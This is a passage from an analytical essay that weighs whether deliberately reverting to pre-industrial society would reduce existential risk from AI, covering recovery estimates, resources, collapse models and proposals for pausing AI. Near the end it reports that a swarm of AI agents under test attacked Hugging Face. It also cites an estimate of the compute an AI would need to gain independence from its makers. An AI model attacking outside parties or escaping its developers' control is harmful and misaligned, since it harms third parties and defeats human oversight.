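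The trend has held among 400,000 Amish, but it may not hold for eight billion people. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that 300 million Amish could not all live in small farming communities in the United States. Many would have to move to cities, where they would meet the outside culture and probably have fewer children. The blog post *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America* attributes high fertility to keeping women at home and poorly educated. If so, fertility could fall within a generation wherever women gained other choices. Hanson expects some groups to assimilate, and he concedes that the others would struggle to defend themselves and run an entire economy.

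Even if Hanson's forecast came true, it would not produce a lasting low-technology world. In his account, the Amish come to dominate because their population grows, and in Kremer's model a growing population restarts invention. Hanson expects innovation to resume after a long delay, once the economy has grown back to its former size. MacAskill also assumes a long delay, after which the population recovers and develops advanced AI again.

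The delay would be permanent only if the population stayed small without dying out. Over ten thousand years, average growth of 0.023 per cent a year multiplies a population by ten, and an average decline of the same size divides it by ten. The only force known to have held growth so close to zero for thousands of years is the Malthusian mechanism, in which a population grows until the land can feed no more people. Under that mechanism, the population would level off only once it was no longer small.

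## Whether industry could be rebuilt from what remains

After a reversion, people would have better crops than any eighteenth-century farmer had, and cities full of refined metal, but miners would already have taken the fuel and ore that were easiest to reach. Whether and how soon industry came back would depend on which of these differences mattered more.

### Estimates of recovery

If a catastrophe killed 99.9 per cent of people and left about eight million, MacAskill thinks the chance that humanity would eventually regain today's technology is well over 95 per cent. He sets no deadline, so a recovery that took 20,000 years would count. A reversionist who only wants to delay AI could therefore accept his estimate and still favour reversion.

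In a draft from 2019 and 2020, Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher whom MacAskill advised, estimated how long recovery might take. When she published it more than two years later, she warned that parts were probably wrong and said she had become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

Rodriguez considers a harder case than reversion, in which survivors lose farming as well as industry. Because farming began independently in several places, she expects it to return within years if the climate allows. She is less sure about industry, but her best guess is that the right conditions for it arise at random after an average of 10,000 years of farming, with a 90 per cent chance that the wait is between 500 and 30,000 years. In her pessimistic case, an industrial revolution as early as Britain's had only a one in ten chance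 of happening, and the average wait is about 90,000 years.

These figures are for people who start with nothing. Rodriguez then estimates how much each thing survivors inherit would speed them up. A value below 1 means it would slow them down.

| Factor | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Population growth and health | 1.1 to 3 times |
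| Institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

The low values multiply to about 2.7 and the high values to 90. Dividing the average waits by these numbers gives her final estimates of 100 to 3,700 years in the best-guess case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic case.

Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and respect for the scientific method, and Rodriguez calls this factor very speculative. Leaving it out, the combined effect ranges from about half to nine times the original speed, and the best-guess estimate becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. Rodriguez is thinking of survivors who want their old life back, whereas reversionists would try to replace these values. She doubts that a rejection of technology could last, since every group would have to share it for ever. But even a few centuries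 of it might weaken the institutions and values behind her faster estimates.

She also asks whether humanity might die out before it recovered. If the average wait for industry is T years and the yearly chance of extinction is e, and both events come at random, the chance that industry comes first is:

1 / (1 + eT)

Human beings and their close relatives have survived natural dangers for so long that the yearly chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000. At that rate, with a wait of 30,000 years, industry has about a 97 per cent chance of recovering before humanity goes extinct. If we use only the shorter record of our own species, the yearly chance of extinction could be as high as 1 in 14,000, which would reduce the chance of recovery to 32 per cent. Neither calculation includes dangers that people create.

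Some readers of the draft found it too pessimistic about recovery, and others too optimistic. One thought that survivors could reach the level of ancient Athens within a century and industrialise within another, since inventors would know what to aim for and governments would pay for cannon and aircraft. Another feared that expensive fuel would keep economic growth too slow to outpace population growth, leaving people in the Malthusian trap. They disagreed about whether ideas or materials would be scarce.

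### Crops, machines and skills

The inherited advantage is clearest in farming. Plant breeders have spent centuries improving wheat, maize and potatoes, and anyone who keeps farming will still have the improved crops. Some modern crops are hybrids whose seeds do not breed true, but seed banks hold older varieties that do. Rodriguez describes how farmers could get potassium from wood ash, nitrogen from manure and phosphorus from crushed bones, and rotate their crops to keep the soil fertile. She thinks this would bring them close to the level of Britain after its agricultural revolution, when one farm worker could feed five others, leaving those five free to become smiths, miners or teachers.

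A little medical knowledge would also prevent many deaths. People who know that germs cause disease can boil water, wash their hands and dig latrines away from wells. Sugar, salt and clean water in the right proportions save many people who would otherwise die of diarrhoea. A strict reversionist may well want to keep these practices because they prevent much suffering. But they would also raise the population, and in Kremer's model more people produce more inventions.

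Surviving machines would let people skip some of the slowest steps of the first industrialisation. A lathe needs an accurate screw to guide its cutting tool, and Rodriguez estimates that craftsmen took two or three centuries to produce the first precise metal one. A survivor who found a good screw in a ruined workshop could use it to cut many more. In the 1980s a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and other hobbyists have since followed his instructions. During the Bosnian War, people built floating river generators from car alternators. These examples show what people can do with parts and knowledge from an industrial society, but they are weaker evidence of what descendants who have never seen a lathe in use could do.

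Lewis Dartnell, who teaches science communication at the University of Westminster, wrote *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to rebuilding civilisation from scratch. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described spending a weekend making glass from sand, seashells and soda ash. He said the Romans could have built a microscope if somebody had told them how. He also thinks ordinary libraries would be less useful than they seem, because their books explain how industry does things now, while a reader who starts with nothing needs to know which simpler tool to make first. His own book covers only a small part of what people would need and leaves out nearly all of mathematics.

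Survivors of an accidental collapse would have most of these things, but survivors of a deliberate reversion might not. Reversionists would presumably scrap the lathes and burn the manuals, although some archives would probably survive. They could not remove the crops without starving people, and the reverted society would still need smiths. It would therefore keep the advantages that support a large population but lose many of those that help people build machines.

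### Coal, charcoal and electricity

Lack of fuel is the most common reason for thinking that industry could not return. Making steel, glass and cement takes a great deal of heat, most of which comes from fossil fuels. MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at 95 per cent or more with present resources, but below 90 per cent if people have used up the easily reached fossil fuels.

Plenty of coal remains for now. Dartnell says large amounts of it lie close to the surface, in China and Russia for example, where miners could dig it from open pits. Rodriguez cites the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. It is a surface mine, so nobody would need deep shafts or pumps to reach the coal.

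The comparison shows that the coal exists, but not how quickly people with picks and carts could mine it. The Wyoming mine uses enormous machines to remove the rock above the seam, and railways to take the coal to distant power stations. The world's total reserves, usually put at about a trillion tonnes, are also a poor guide, because they include deep seams that only modern companies can mine. A reverted society would need coal it could reach by hand, close to a river or to its workshops. Britain had such coal in the eighteenth century. Many regions never had any, but one region that did could be enough to break a worldwide ban on industry.

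Oil is scarcer, and Dartnell thinks a new society would struggle to find much because companies have become so good at extracting it. This would hinder motor transport and the chemical industry more than the first stages of industrialisation, since Britain industrialised before it used much oil.

People without coal could use charcoal, as European ironmasters did for centuries. It burns hot and contains little sulphur. Dartnell points out that Brazilian companies still make a good deal of their steel with it, and that after a collapse forests would grow back over abandoned fields within a decade or two. Wood would become harder to get later, when a growing population wanted the land for food. Britain faced this problem in Elizabethan times, when wood near the towns became expensive and people turned to coal.

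The historian E. A. Wrigley estimated that replacing the coal England and Wales burned in about 1850 with wood would have taken a woodland roughly one and a half times the size of England. Charcoal could support a small iron industry almost anywhere, but an industry on the scale of Victorian Britain's would need the forests of a much larger country and some way to transport the fuel. The Brazilian mills are only partial evidence that this could work, because an industrial economy supplies their trucks and furnaces.

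Water and wind could provide electricity. Dartnell imagines a windmill that looks medieval but turns a generator, which needs only magnets, copper wire and knowledge of electromagnetism. Rodriguez cites a test in which researchers fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours in a year. An average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of total energy a year and an average American about 90,000, so one such mill would cover the energy use of one European, or about half that of an American. It could do far more for a village that wanted only a few lamps, a telegraph and a workshop.

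Dartnell does not believe that people could go straight to solar panels. The cells need silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips, so a society would already have to be industrial to make them. Mirrors are easier to make and could focus sunlight to boil water for a steam engine. They would be less useful for smelting metal or making cement, which need intense heat in one place, and even industrial societies have not fully worked out how to use mirrors for this.

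In a 2015 essay, Dartnell considered whether civilisation could recover without any fossil fuels. According to the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, he answered "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult", and his best suggestion was to burn wood for heat and use renewable sources for electricity. Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit* is more pessimistic. It argues that most modern technology plausibly owes its existence to fossil fuels, because computers, lasers and perhaps even bicycles appeared only after people began to burn them in quantity. This order of events suggests that the fuels were necessary but doesn't prove it. Bicycles need modest amounts of good steel and rubber, and charcoal could supply the heat for both. Chip factories are a more convincing example because they depend on so many other industries.

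Lack of fossil fuel would therefore probably slow the return of industry without preventing it, and it would slow the technology needed for AI more than it would slow the steam engine. That is close to what a reversionist would want. But there is still coal in the ground, and a society that found it would not face this delay.

### Metals and phosphorus

Miners have also taken the richest ores, but most of the metal is now at the surface. Dartnell argues that even badly corroded metal is a rich ore. A thousand years from now, people could dig the frame of a collapsed skyscraper out of the ruins of London and smelt it with seventeenth-century methods. Scrap's advantage over ore is greatest for scarcer metals. Modern copper mines often work rock that contains less than 1 per cent copper, while the wiring in a ruined building is nearly pure copper.

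However, this supply would shrink. Iron rusts, and over many centuries wind and water scatter the rust. Recycling loses some metal too. Assuming people lost 5 per cent each time they melted down their scrap, half would be gone after about 14 rounds, or 140 years at one round per decade. Careful smiths might melt down tools much less often. Iron would hardly run out in any case, since it makes up about 5 per cent of the earth's crust and low-grade ore is common. Shortages of copper and tin would be a bigger problem, especially for wiring generators.

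Other materials are harder to reuse. Broken concrete is useful mainly as rubble. Miners have emptied most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur deposits, so chemists would have to get the sulphur for sulphuric acid from pyrite, a common mineral that takes more skill to process.

Phosphorus is the most disputed resource. Crops need it, and modern farmers get it from phosphate rock. One of Rodriguez's readers argued that much of the mined phosphorus has already washed into lakes and the sea, and that the remaining rock would be harder to reach. Rodriguez thinks enough rock remains for several centuries of farming. Bones and manure could help feed a small population in the meantime, but they only return phosphorus that came from the soil, so they would not support today's harvests.

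### Whether each recovery would be harder than the last

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argues that even a successful recovery would leave people worse off. In his analogy, a civilisation lives on apples from a very tall tree and keeps building longer ladders to reach them. If it collapses, it has to start again with short ladders, but the lowest branches are already bare. Each new civilisation picks higher up the tree, which makes starting again harder for the next.

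The argument concerns what happens after recovery. Once people can build weapons that could destroy their own civilisation, they live with some risk each year until they have spread to other stars, where no single disaster could reach them all. If r is the yearly risk and N is the number of years this dangerous period would last at our own pace, the chance that the kth civilisation gets through it is:

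(1 − r)^(N × f^(k−1))

The friction, f, measures how much longer each civilisation takes than the one before because resources are harder to obtain. With f = 4, the second civilisation spends four times as long in danger as the first, and the third spends 16 times as long.

Suppose that r is 0.1 per cent and N is 120 years, of which 80 have passed since the first nuclear weapons. We then have a 96 per cent chance of getting through the remaining 40. A second civilisation would have to get through the whole period, and its chance would be 89 per cent if resources make no difference, 62 per cent if the friction is 4, and 15 per cent if it is 16. In the last case, a collapse that killed nobody in the long run would still destroy most of humanity's prospects.

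The argument is weak because nobody knows how large the friction is. The contributor bases his range loosely on how much energy different fuels yield for the energy spent on getting them, and admits that a sensible estimate is extremely hard to make. One critic replied that the conclusion depends entirely on the numbers, and doubted that ordinary catastrophes matter nearly as much as extinction. The formula also keeps the yearly risk constant however slowly people advance. But if expensive energy slowed the building of spacecraft, it might also slow the building of missiles, and a poorer civilisation might then be less dangerous each year.

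Rodriguez and Shulman have suggested that the next civilisation might industrialise as easily as ours did because we have left so much refined material behind. The contributor answers that this material would help only a little, and mainly the first successor, provided it arose within a few centuries. Their views are closer than they look, because Rodriguez thinks resources would allow one recovery or perhaps a few, but is much less sure about many. A single reversion would therefore probably leave enough resources to rebuild industry, but a world that repeatedly industrialised and reverted might eventually be unable to start again.

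### Models of repeated collapse

The same contributor had earlier built a more general model, which divides the future into seven states: extinction, a struggle for survival, pre-industrial life, industrial life, the dangerous period, settlement of several planets and settlement of other stars. The model is a Markov chain, meaning that each state has fixed probabilities of leading to the others. A nuclear war, for example, might move people from the dangerous period back to pre-industrial life, from which they could advance again.

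In the simplest version, earlier collapses do not affect the odds. If each attempt ends in success with probability s, in extinction with probability e, and otherwise in another collapse, the chance of eventual success is:

s / (s + e)

If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of extinction, the chance of eventual success is 80 per cent, even though three attempts in four end in collapse. If the chance of success instead halves after each collapse while the chance of extinction stays at 5 per cent, the chance of eventual success falls to about 33 per cent. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate why resource depletion matters. It means that each collapse uses up one of a limited number of good chances, when it would otherwise mostly cause delay.

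The model does not record how long people stay in each state, which is a serious omission for a question about reversion. Its author notes that a society starting again after 10,000 years might be better off than one starting after 500, because forests would have regrown and the extra carbon dioxide would have left the air. However, scrap metal would be in worse condition by then.

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, include time directly. They simulate ten imagined futures over 1,000 years, originally to study how often a distant observer could detect a technological civilisation. In each active year technology grows by a fixed amount and the stock of resources, which starts at R₀, falls by δ. Civilisation collapses when the stock reaches zero or when a random disaster strikes. Part of its technology survives. Nothing then happens for a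 number of years called the recovery delay, after which the stock returns to a share of R₀ called the recovery fraction, or r_f. Every active period after the first can therefore last at most:

r_f × R₀ / δ years

The lowest result comes from a future called "Living with the Land", a low-impact society within ecological limits. It starts with a stock of 600 units and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. After another 100 years it recovers a tenth of that stock, uses it up in 24 years, and collapses again. It is active for only about 38 per cent of the millennium.

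The inputs largely determine this result, so it does not show that simple societies are fragile. Blanco and colleagues gave this supposedly low-impact society the highest depletion rate of the ten. They gave two other futures no depletion and no disasters, so those two could never collapse. They say that values such as the recovery fraction and delay are consistent assumptions rather than measurements. Although seven of the ten futures collapsed in every one of 200 runs, this is not evidence that real civilisations collapse 70 per cent of the time.

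When Blanco and colleagues varied the inputs one at a time, the depletion rate and the recovery fraction usually mattered most, although in one future, random disasters did. The length of the recovery delay mattered less. A small change to an input near a threshold could turn a mostly dormant civilisation into a mostly active one.

Two assumptions limit what we can learn from the model about reversion. First, recovery always happens, and within about a century in all ten futures, whereas Rodriguez allows for up to 33,000 years, so the model cannot be used to test whether industry would return at all. Second, each recovery restores the same share of the original stock, so the tenth civilisation inherits as much as the second, which is the opposite of the apple-tree argument. If each recovery restored only 35 per cent of the previous stock, a civilisation whose first active period lasted 600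 years would have 210 years in its second, about 74 in its third and about 26 in its fourth.

### The price of making reversion last

A reversionist who wants only a delay needs industry to be absent for a long time and then to return safely. These aims conflict, because good books, accessible coal and a respect for experiment would make recovery both more likely and quicker. Removing them would lengthen the delay but also increase the chance that industry never returned.

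Blanco and colleagues recommend "recovery kits", stores of essential knowledge that would help survivors rebuild. Dartnell likes the idea of libraries around the world with large markers to guide people to them. Reversionists who hid such a library for wiser descendants could not control who found it. A ruler who wanted cannon could use the books just as well as wiser people could, and would probably have more reason to look for them. A lock that only an advanced society could open would not help, since that society would already have most of the knowledge inside.

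Someone who wants AI never to exist has to make sure that people cannot rebuild industry even if they want to. Nobody could then undo the decision if alignment turned out to be easier than the founders thought, or if their descendants faced a new disease or an approaching asteroid that only an industrial society could deal with. They would have no factories, and perhaps no easily obtained fuel with which to start building them. A government can end a pause on AI by repealing a law, and reversion is more secure than a pause only to the extent that it removes the option to change course.

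## Whether the delay would lower the risk from AI

Unless low technology were permanent, people would eventually rebuild industry and could then develop advanced AI. The delay would reduce the danger only if they handled AI better than people are likely to now, by enough to outweigh the risks of reversion itself.

### Sisyphus risk

MacAskill has examined a closely related danger, which he calls Sisyphus risk. Humanity might survive the arrival of superintelligence, only for a war or pandemic to set technology back by a century or more. The survivors' descendants would then have to develop advanced AI and solve the alignment problem again, probably without the old AI systems.

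Let p be the chance of an existential catastrophe the first time, and q the chance that a civilisation that survives then suffers such a setback. If the rerun is as dangerous as the first attempt, the total risk is:

p + (1 − p)qp

MacAskill sets p at 17 per cent, roughly the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk from all causes this century, and supposes that q is 10 per cent. The rerun then adds 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 1.4 percentage points, which brings the total to 18.4 per cent.

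The setbacks he considers happen after people have built advanced AI, so people who have already survived the risk once have to take it again. Reversion would happen before advanced AI and would replace our attempt with a later one. His formula therefore does not apply directly, but a similar calculation does.

### A break-even calculation

The probabilities here are invented, and the calculation is only an illustration. Let p₁ be the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI if people carry on as they are, and p₂ the risk in a rerun. Reversion itself ends in extinction with probability x, and low technology turns out to be permanent with probability s. Otherwise people rebuild industry and face the rerun, so the total risk after reversion is:

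x + (1 − x − s)p₂

This is lower than p₁ only if:

p₂ < (p₁ − x) / (1 − x − s)

If p₁ is 20 per cent and x and s are both 5 per cent, p₂ must be below 15/90, or 16.7 per cent. This is the limit if permanent low technology counts as a safe outcome. If it counts as a catastrophe, because humanity would have lost most of what it could have achieved, s must be added to the risk of reversion, and the limit falls to 10/90, or 11.1 per cent.

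| Risk from AI now (p₁) | Highest acceptable p₂ if permanent low technology is safe | Highest acceptable p₂ if it is a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 0% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 44.4% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 88.9% |

Someone who puts the present risk at 10 per cent would need the rerun to be about half as dangerous. At 50 per cent, the rerun would not have to be any safer, provided that permanent low technology is acceptable. Reversion kills everyone in 5 per cent of cases and keeps people away from AI for ever in another 5 per cent, and at that level of risk these two effects cancel out. At 90 per cent, reversion would lower the total risk even if the rerun were slightly more dangerous. This may be why reversion appeals almost only to people who are nearly certain that AI will kill everyone.

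The result also depends on x and s, for which there is little evidence. MacAskill's estimate that humanity would very probably recover from losing 99.9 per cent of its people suggests that both could be small after an accidental collapse. If each were 1 per cent, the limit for a present risk of 20 per cent would rise to 19.4 per cent. Reversionists who deliberately made recovery difficult would increase s, and perhaps x.

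### Whether a second attempt would go differently

In the discussion of MacAskill's draft, the philosopher Simon Goldstein raised a problem for any argument about reruns. If you toss a fair coin twice, the second toss may come out differently from the first. But if a coin has either two heads or two tails and you don't know which, you might give each result a 50 per cent chance even though every toss will come out the same. Alignment might be like the trick coin. It may be either easy enough for people to solve or too hard for them, in which case a rerun would end the same way.

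In MacAskill's case this is good news, because a civilisation that has aligned a superintelligence once knows it can be done. Reversion would happen before anyone could learn that. If there is a 20 per cent chance that alignment is too hard, p₁ and p₂ are both 20 per cent. Reversion with x and s at 5 per cent then raises the total risk to 23 per cent, because reversion is itself dangerous.

Another reader pointed out that most real risks lie somewhere between the two coins, because we are unsure how large the element of chance is. That is surely right, but it doesn't support reversion, because tossing a fair coin next century instead of today doesn't improve the odds. For p₂ to be lower than p₁, people in the rerun would have to be better prepared, through better research or institutions.

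### What people would know about alignment

MacAskill expects most alignment research to disappear in a collapse, partly because computer files decay. The rest of the field's knowledge is tacit, and very few people know which training methods helped, which failed and how to interpret odd behaviour in a model. A collapse that killed 90 to 99 per cent of the population would leave hardly any of them alive, and the survivors would be occupied with finding food.

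He suggests printing the main results on durable paper or microfilm, or etching them in metal, and storing copies in several places. This would cost little and might help a great deal. But such an archive would be a problem for a reversionist, because it is hard to explain how to align a system without explaining something about how to build it.

One reader of the draft thought the important question was how much more people would forget about alignment than about building AI. By that standard, the worst outcome would be a society that could build powerful systems but had lost all the safety research. But the same reader also wondered whether keeping the knowledge of how to build AI might help. If computing power were the main obstacle the second time, people who already understood AI could do useful safety work while they waited for faster machines.

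A different reader expected people to rediscover much of alignment along with AI. Many of today's alignment methods use reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for some outputs to make those outputs more likely. Developers use similar techniques to make systems more capable, so a society that found one use would probably find the other. But nobody knows whether these methods will work on a superintelligence. If they don't, rediscovering them would only bring people back to our present position.

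AI might also develop faster the second time. Researchers built simple neural networks in the 1950s, then spent decades on other approaches before neural networks came to dominate AI. Someone who found an old textbook could skip most of that. One of MacAskill's readers also expected investment in AI to begin earlier. Alignment researchers would then have fewer years to study models too weak to do much harm before dangerous ones appeared.

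### Wiser or worse institutions

A civilisation that had given up industry out of fear of AI might treat AI with great caution when it became possible again. MacAskill allows for this, but he doubts that such memories help much, since the Spanish flu of 1918 did not prepare people for Covid-19. One reader disagreed and thought experience of earlier pandemics had improved the response to Covid-19, for example by helping scientists develop vaccines quickly. People who reverted before building advanced AI would pass on only a warning, because their descendants would have no disaster to remember, except perhaps the reversion itself.

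MacAskill thinks the rerun would probably be more dangerous than the first attempt. He believes today's society is unusually liberal and democratic and is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he adds that this is a low bar. A society that arose after a collapse would probably be closer to the average, and therefore worse. In one of his examples, the risk from AI is 5 per cent now and 20 per cent in the rerun. If the risk now is 5 per cent and x is also 5 per cent, reversion could not reduce the total risk even if the rerun were perfectly safe.

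If today's society is handling AI unusually badly, the same reasoning supports reversion, since a new society would probably do better. We can't tell whether it is by comparing ourselves with other civilisations, because no other has come this close to advanced AI.

However, if a ban on industry were still in force, it would affect which society reached AI in a rerun. The first to rebuild industry would be whoever was most willing to break the ban, quite possibly a ruler who wanted better weapons. Such a ruler seems unlikely to develop AI carefully. On the other hand, a country that industrialised a century before its rivals would have no competitor to race against, so it could develop AI slowly, unlike the companies and governments developing it now.

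### Yudkowsky's case for slower growth

The argument for having more time is older than the current calls to slow AI down. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that slower economic growth would improve the odds of "friendly" AI, his term at the time for safe AI. In his view, safety research depends on a long series of insights, each building on the one before, so adding researchers does little to speed it up. Builders of unsafe AI can more easily divide the work among many teams, combine whatever seems to help, and use faster computers in place of good theory, so growth helps them more. He wrote that he would prefer a world where the deadline was 2055 to one where it was 2035.

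Suppose that alignment takes 40 years however much anyone spends, and that building unsafe AI takes 80 units of work. An economy that does four units a year builds unsafe AI after 20 years, when alignment is only half finished. If it does two units a year instead, both are ready after 40 years.

Yudkowsky asked whether a good person should avoid chances to speed up the world economy, but he did not recommend trying to slow it. Many readers of his post disagreed. Some said that if all research slowed down equally, safe and unsafe AI would arrive later but in the same order. Others thought that a stagnant economy would make people more bitter and less willing to cooperate, or that desperate governments would take more technological risks to restore growth. One critic split the argument into separate claims and put the chance that all of them were true below 1 per cent. Yudkowsky answered that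 anyone can make an event look improbable, even the moon landings, by listing enough supposedly necessary steps and ignoring the other ways it could happen.

*Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, accepts his other assumptions but reaches the opposite conclusion. When people become more productive, each researcher gets more done in a lifetime, partly because better technology saves time on everything else. One person can then finish a series of steps that would otherwise pass through several people, each of whom must first learn what the last one knew. Growth should therefore help research that depends on long chains of insight.

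One commenter extended Yudkowsky's reasoning to reversion. The commenter wrote that people who stayed at the level of the Roman Empire would never have to worry about unsafe AI, but that this didn't make staying there a good thing. Someone replied that implausible extremes were a poor way to argue, since people would also die within hours if everyone suddenly had unlimited computing power.

Yudkowsky's argument does not extend easily to reversion, even if he was right about growth. A slower economy still has universities, and safety researchers in it can keep building on one another's work. In a pre-industrial world most people would spend their days growing food, and nobody would continue the research after the last researchers died. The extra centuries would help only if the reverted society supported scholars who worked on AI theory with pen and paper, which a government trying to make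 people forget AI would be very unlikely to allow.

It is also doubtful that such scholars could achieve much. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops such models, so he has an interest in concluding that researchers need them. But if he is even partly right, a year or two of work with today's models would do more for alignment than five hundred years without computers.

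### Risk that depends on time and risk that depends on invention

Economists have modelled how growth affects existential risk, and Goff (2025) explains two terms from this work. A state risk is one people face every year they spend at a given level of technology, such as the risk of nuclear war while countries have nuclear weapons. A transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once the invention is established.

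Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons why speeding up all technology equally may make a catastrophe less likely in the long run. People spend less time at each dangerous level, and they get richer sooner, which makes them willing to give up more for safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses an earlier model by Aschenbrenner in which faster growth can likewise increase the danger in each year but reduce the total, because there are fewer dangerous years. One reader of *Existential risk and economic growth*, a forum post about the earlier model, objected that its charts cover hundreds of years, that faster growth appeared to make extinction more likely over the first hundred, and that people who worry about AI mostly expect the matter to be settled within that time.

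In a later version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. They assume that some risky technology already exists, so standing still would leave people exposed to it. This is a good argument against stopping at today's level of technology, which includes nuclear weapons, but a weaker one against reversion, because a pre-industrial world would have no nuclear weapons or laboratories that could engineer a virus.

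Transition risk is a bigger problem for reversion. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner as saying that permanent stagnation can lower this risk by avoiding dangerous experiments altogether, but that changing only when they happen leaves the total risk the same. The speed of experimentation matters only if the danger grows faster than the speed does. For example, if the danger in any year is proportional to the square of the number of experiments that year, ten experiments in one year carry ten times as much risk as one experiment a year for ten years.

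On this account, people need to move more slowly while they are developing advanced AI. Reversion would delay that development without ensuring a slower pace. If the people redeveloping the technology had old textbooks and knew what to aim for, they might go faster than we are going now. They would also have to pass through every earlier level of technology again, including the decades with nuclear weapons but no AI. On Ord's estimates, that would add little to the risk of extinction, since he puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in a thousand over a century.

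### Natural extinction during a long delay

A low-technology world would also remain exposed to asteroids, giant volcanic eruptions and other natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how large the yearly risk could be. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving that long is:

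(1 − μ)^200,000

If μ were 1 in 14,000, this probability would be less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If μ were 1 in 87,000, it would be about 10 per cent, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. The earlier limit of 1 in 870,000 comes from the longer history of the genus *Homo*. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered the objection that only survivors can look back at such a record, and judged that it was unlikely to affect the bounds.

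Each figure below gives the chance of natural extinction if the yearly risk were exactly at one of these limits.

| Length of the low-technology period | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.1% | 1.1% | 6.9% |
| 10,000 years | 1.1% | 10.9% | 51% |
| 100,000 years | 10.9% | 68% | 99.9% |

The evidence applies unusually well to a reverted world, because nearly all of those 200,000 years passed without industry. If anything, it overstates the danger, since several hundred million farmers on every continent would be harder to wipe out than the much smaller Stone Age populations.

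For a delay of a few centuries, the risk of natural extinction hardly matters. Over 10,000 years, it could affect the break-even calculation. With p₁ at 20 per cent and x and s each at 5 per cent before natural risks, a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 over that period would lower the limit for p₂ from 16.7 to about 15.6 per cent. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 would lower it to about 5.9 per cent. A permanently low-technology world would eventually face a natural disaster it could not survive, although that might take hundreds of thousands of years or more.

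### Delays that keep industry

If people could delay AI without giving up industry, x and s would be close to zero. The limit for p₂ would then be close to p₁, so almost any improvement in safety would make the delay worthwhile. Researchers could also keep working in the meantime.

The most drastic proposal of this kind would limit computers to roughly what people could buy in 1985. A LessWrong contributor estimates that a computer with 64 kilobytes of storage could not run an AI able to gain independence from its makers, and that 2 megabytes would also very probably be too little. Advanced AI systems use at least a gigabyte of memory and often far more. The contributor would gladly exchange a computer with 24 gigabytes of memory for one with 512 kilobytes, about one fifty-thousandth as much, if that removed the existential risk from AI and nuclear weapons.

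These are rough estimates by one person. The limit is also lower than "1985" suggests, because the Cray-2, a supercomputer that went on sale that year, had about two gigabytes of memory. Inspectors would have to ban such machines and stop people from wiring large numbers of small ones together. Still, this would be a far smaller sacrifice than reversion, since people in 1985 had antibiotics, tractors and synthetic fertiliser. Advanced chipmaking skills would fade, so people could not quickly return to modern computing if they abandoned the limit.

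A milder version would freeze computing power at its present level. Suppose that companies would otherwise build dangerous AI in T years, that the computing power they use grows by a factor h each year, and that better software has the same effect as multiplying computing power by a factor a each year. If only software goes on improving, the extra delay is:

T × ln h / ln a

A participant in another LessWrong discussion used estimates from the research group Epoch, which put h at 4 to 5 and a at 3. With these values, a freeze would add about seven years if dangerous AI were five years away. The calculation assumes that software would improve as quickly as before, which is doubtful because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The delay could be longer than seven years if nobody secretly built more chips.

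Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. On the If Anyone Builds It site, they say that their aim is "not to burn all technology because we hate technology", and argue that a ban on research into more advanced AI need not affect most people, who do not own data centres. Today's chatbots and self-driving cars could stay in use, and work on narrow medical AI could continue under supervision. Governments would have to make sure that nobody used AI chips to build more capable systems, and could permit more if they had better ways of checking. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest building shutdown switches into the chips, though they accept that these would not be enough on their own.

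Such a treaty would leave other dangerous technologies in place. The blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, but he thinks that without AI there is at least a 50 per cent chance that we will be dead or in severe decline within a century. He worries most about synthetic biology, followed by economic stagnation and political decay, and therefore favours only short pauses. Reversion would have the advantage over a treaty of removing biology laboratories as well as AI, but it would also cause the poverty he fears, so his argument does not favour reversion overall. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum found Alexander's outlook far too gloomy, and noted that regulators have held back single industries, such as nuclear power in the United States, while the rest of society carried on. Most of the examples in that post lasted about 50 years,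 so they are weak evidence about a ban meant to last a thousand years.

### The calls of 2026 to pace AI development

A delay gained much wider support in 2026. In September, Amodei wrote that companies should improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that in July a swarm of agents OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

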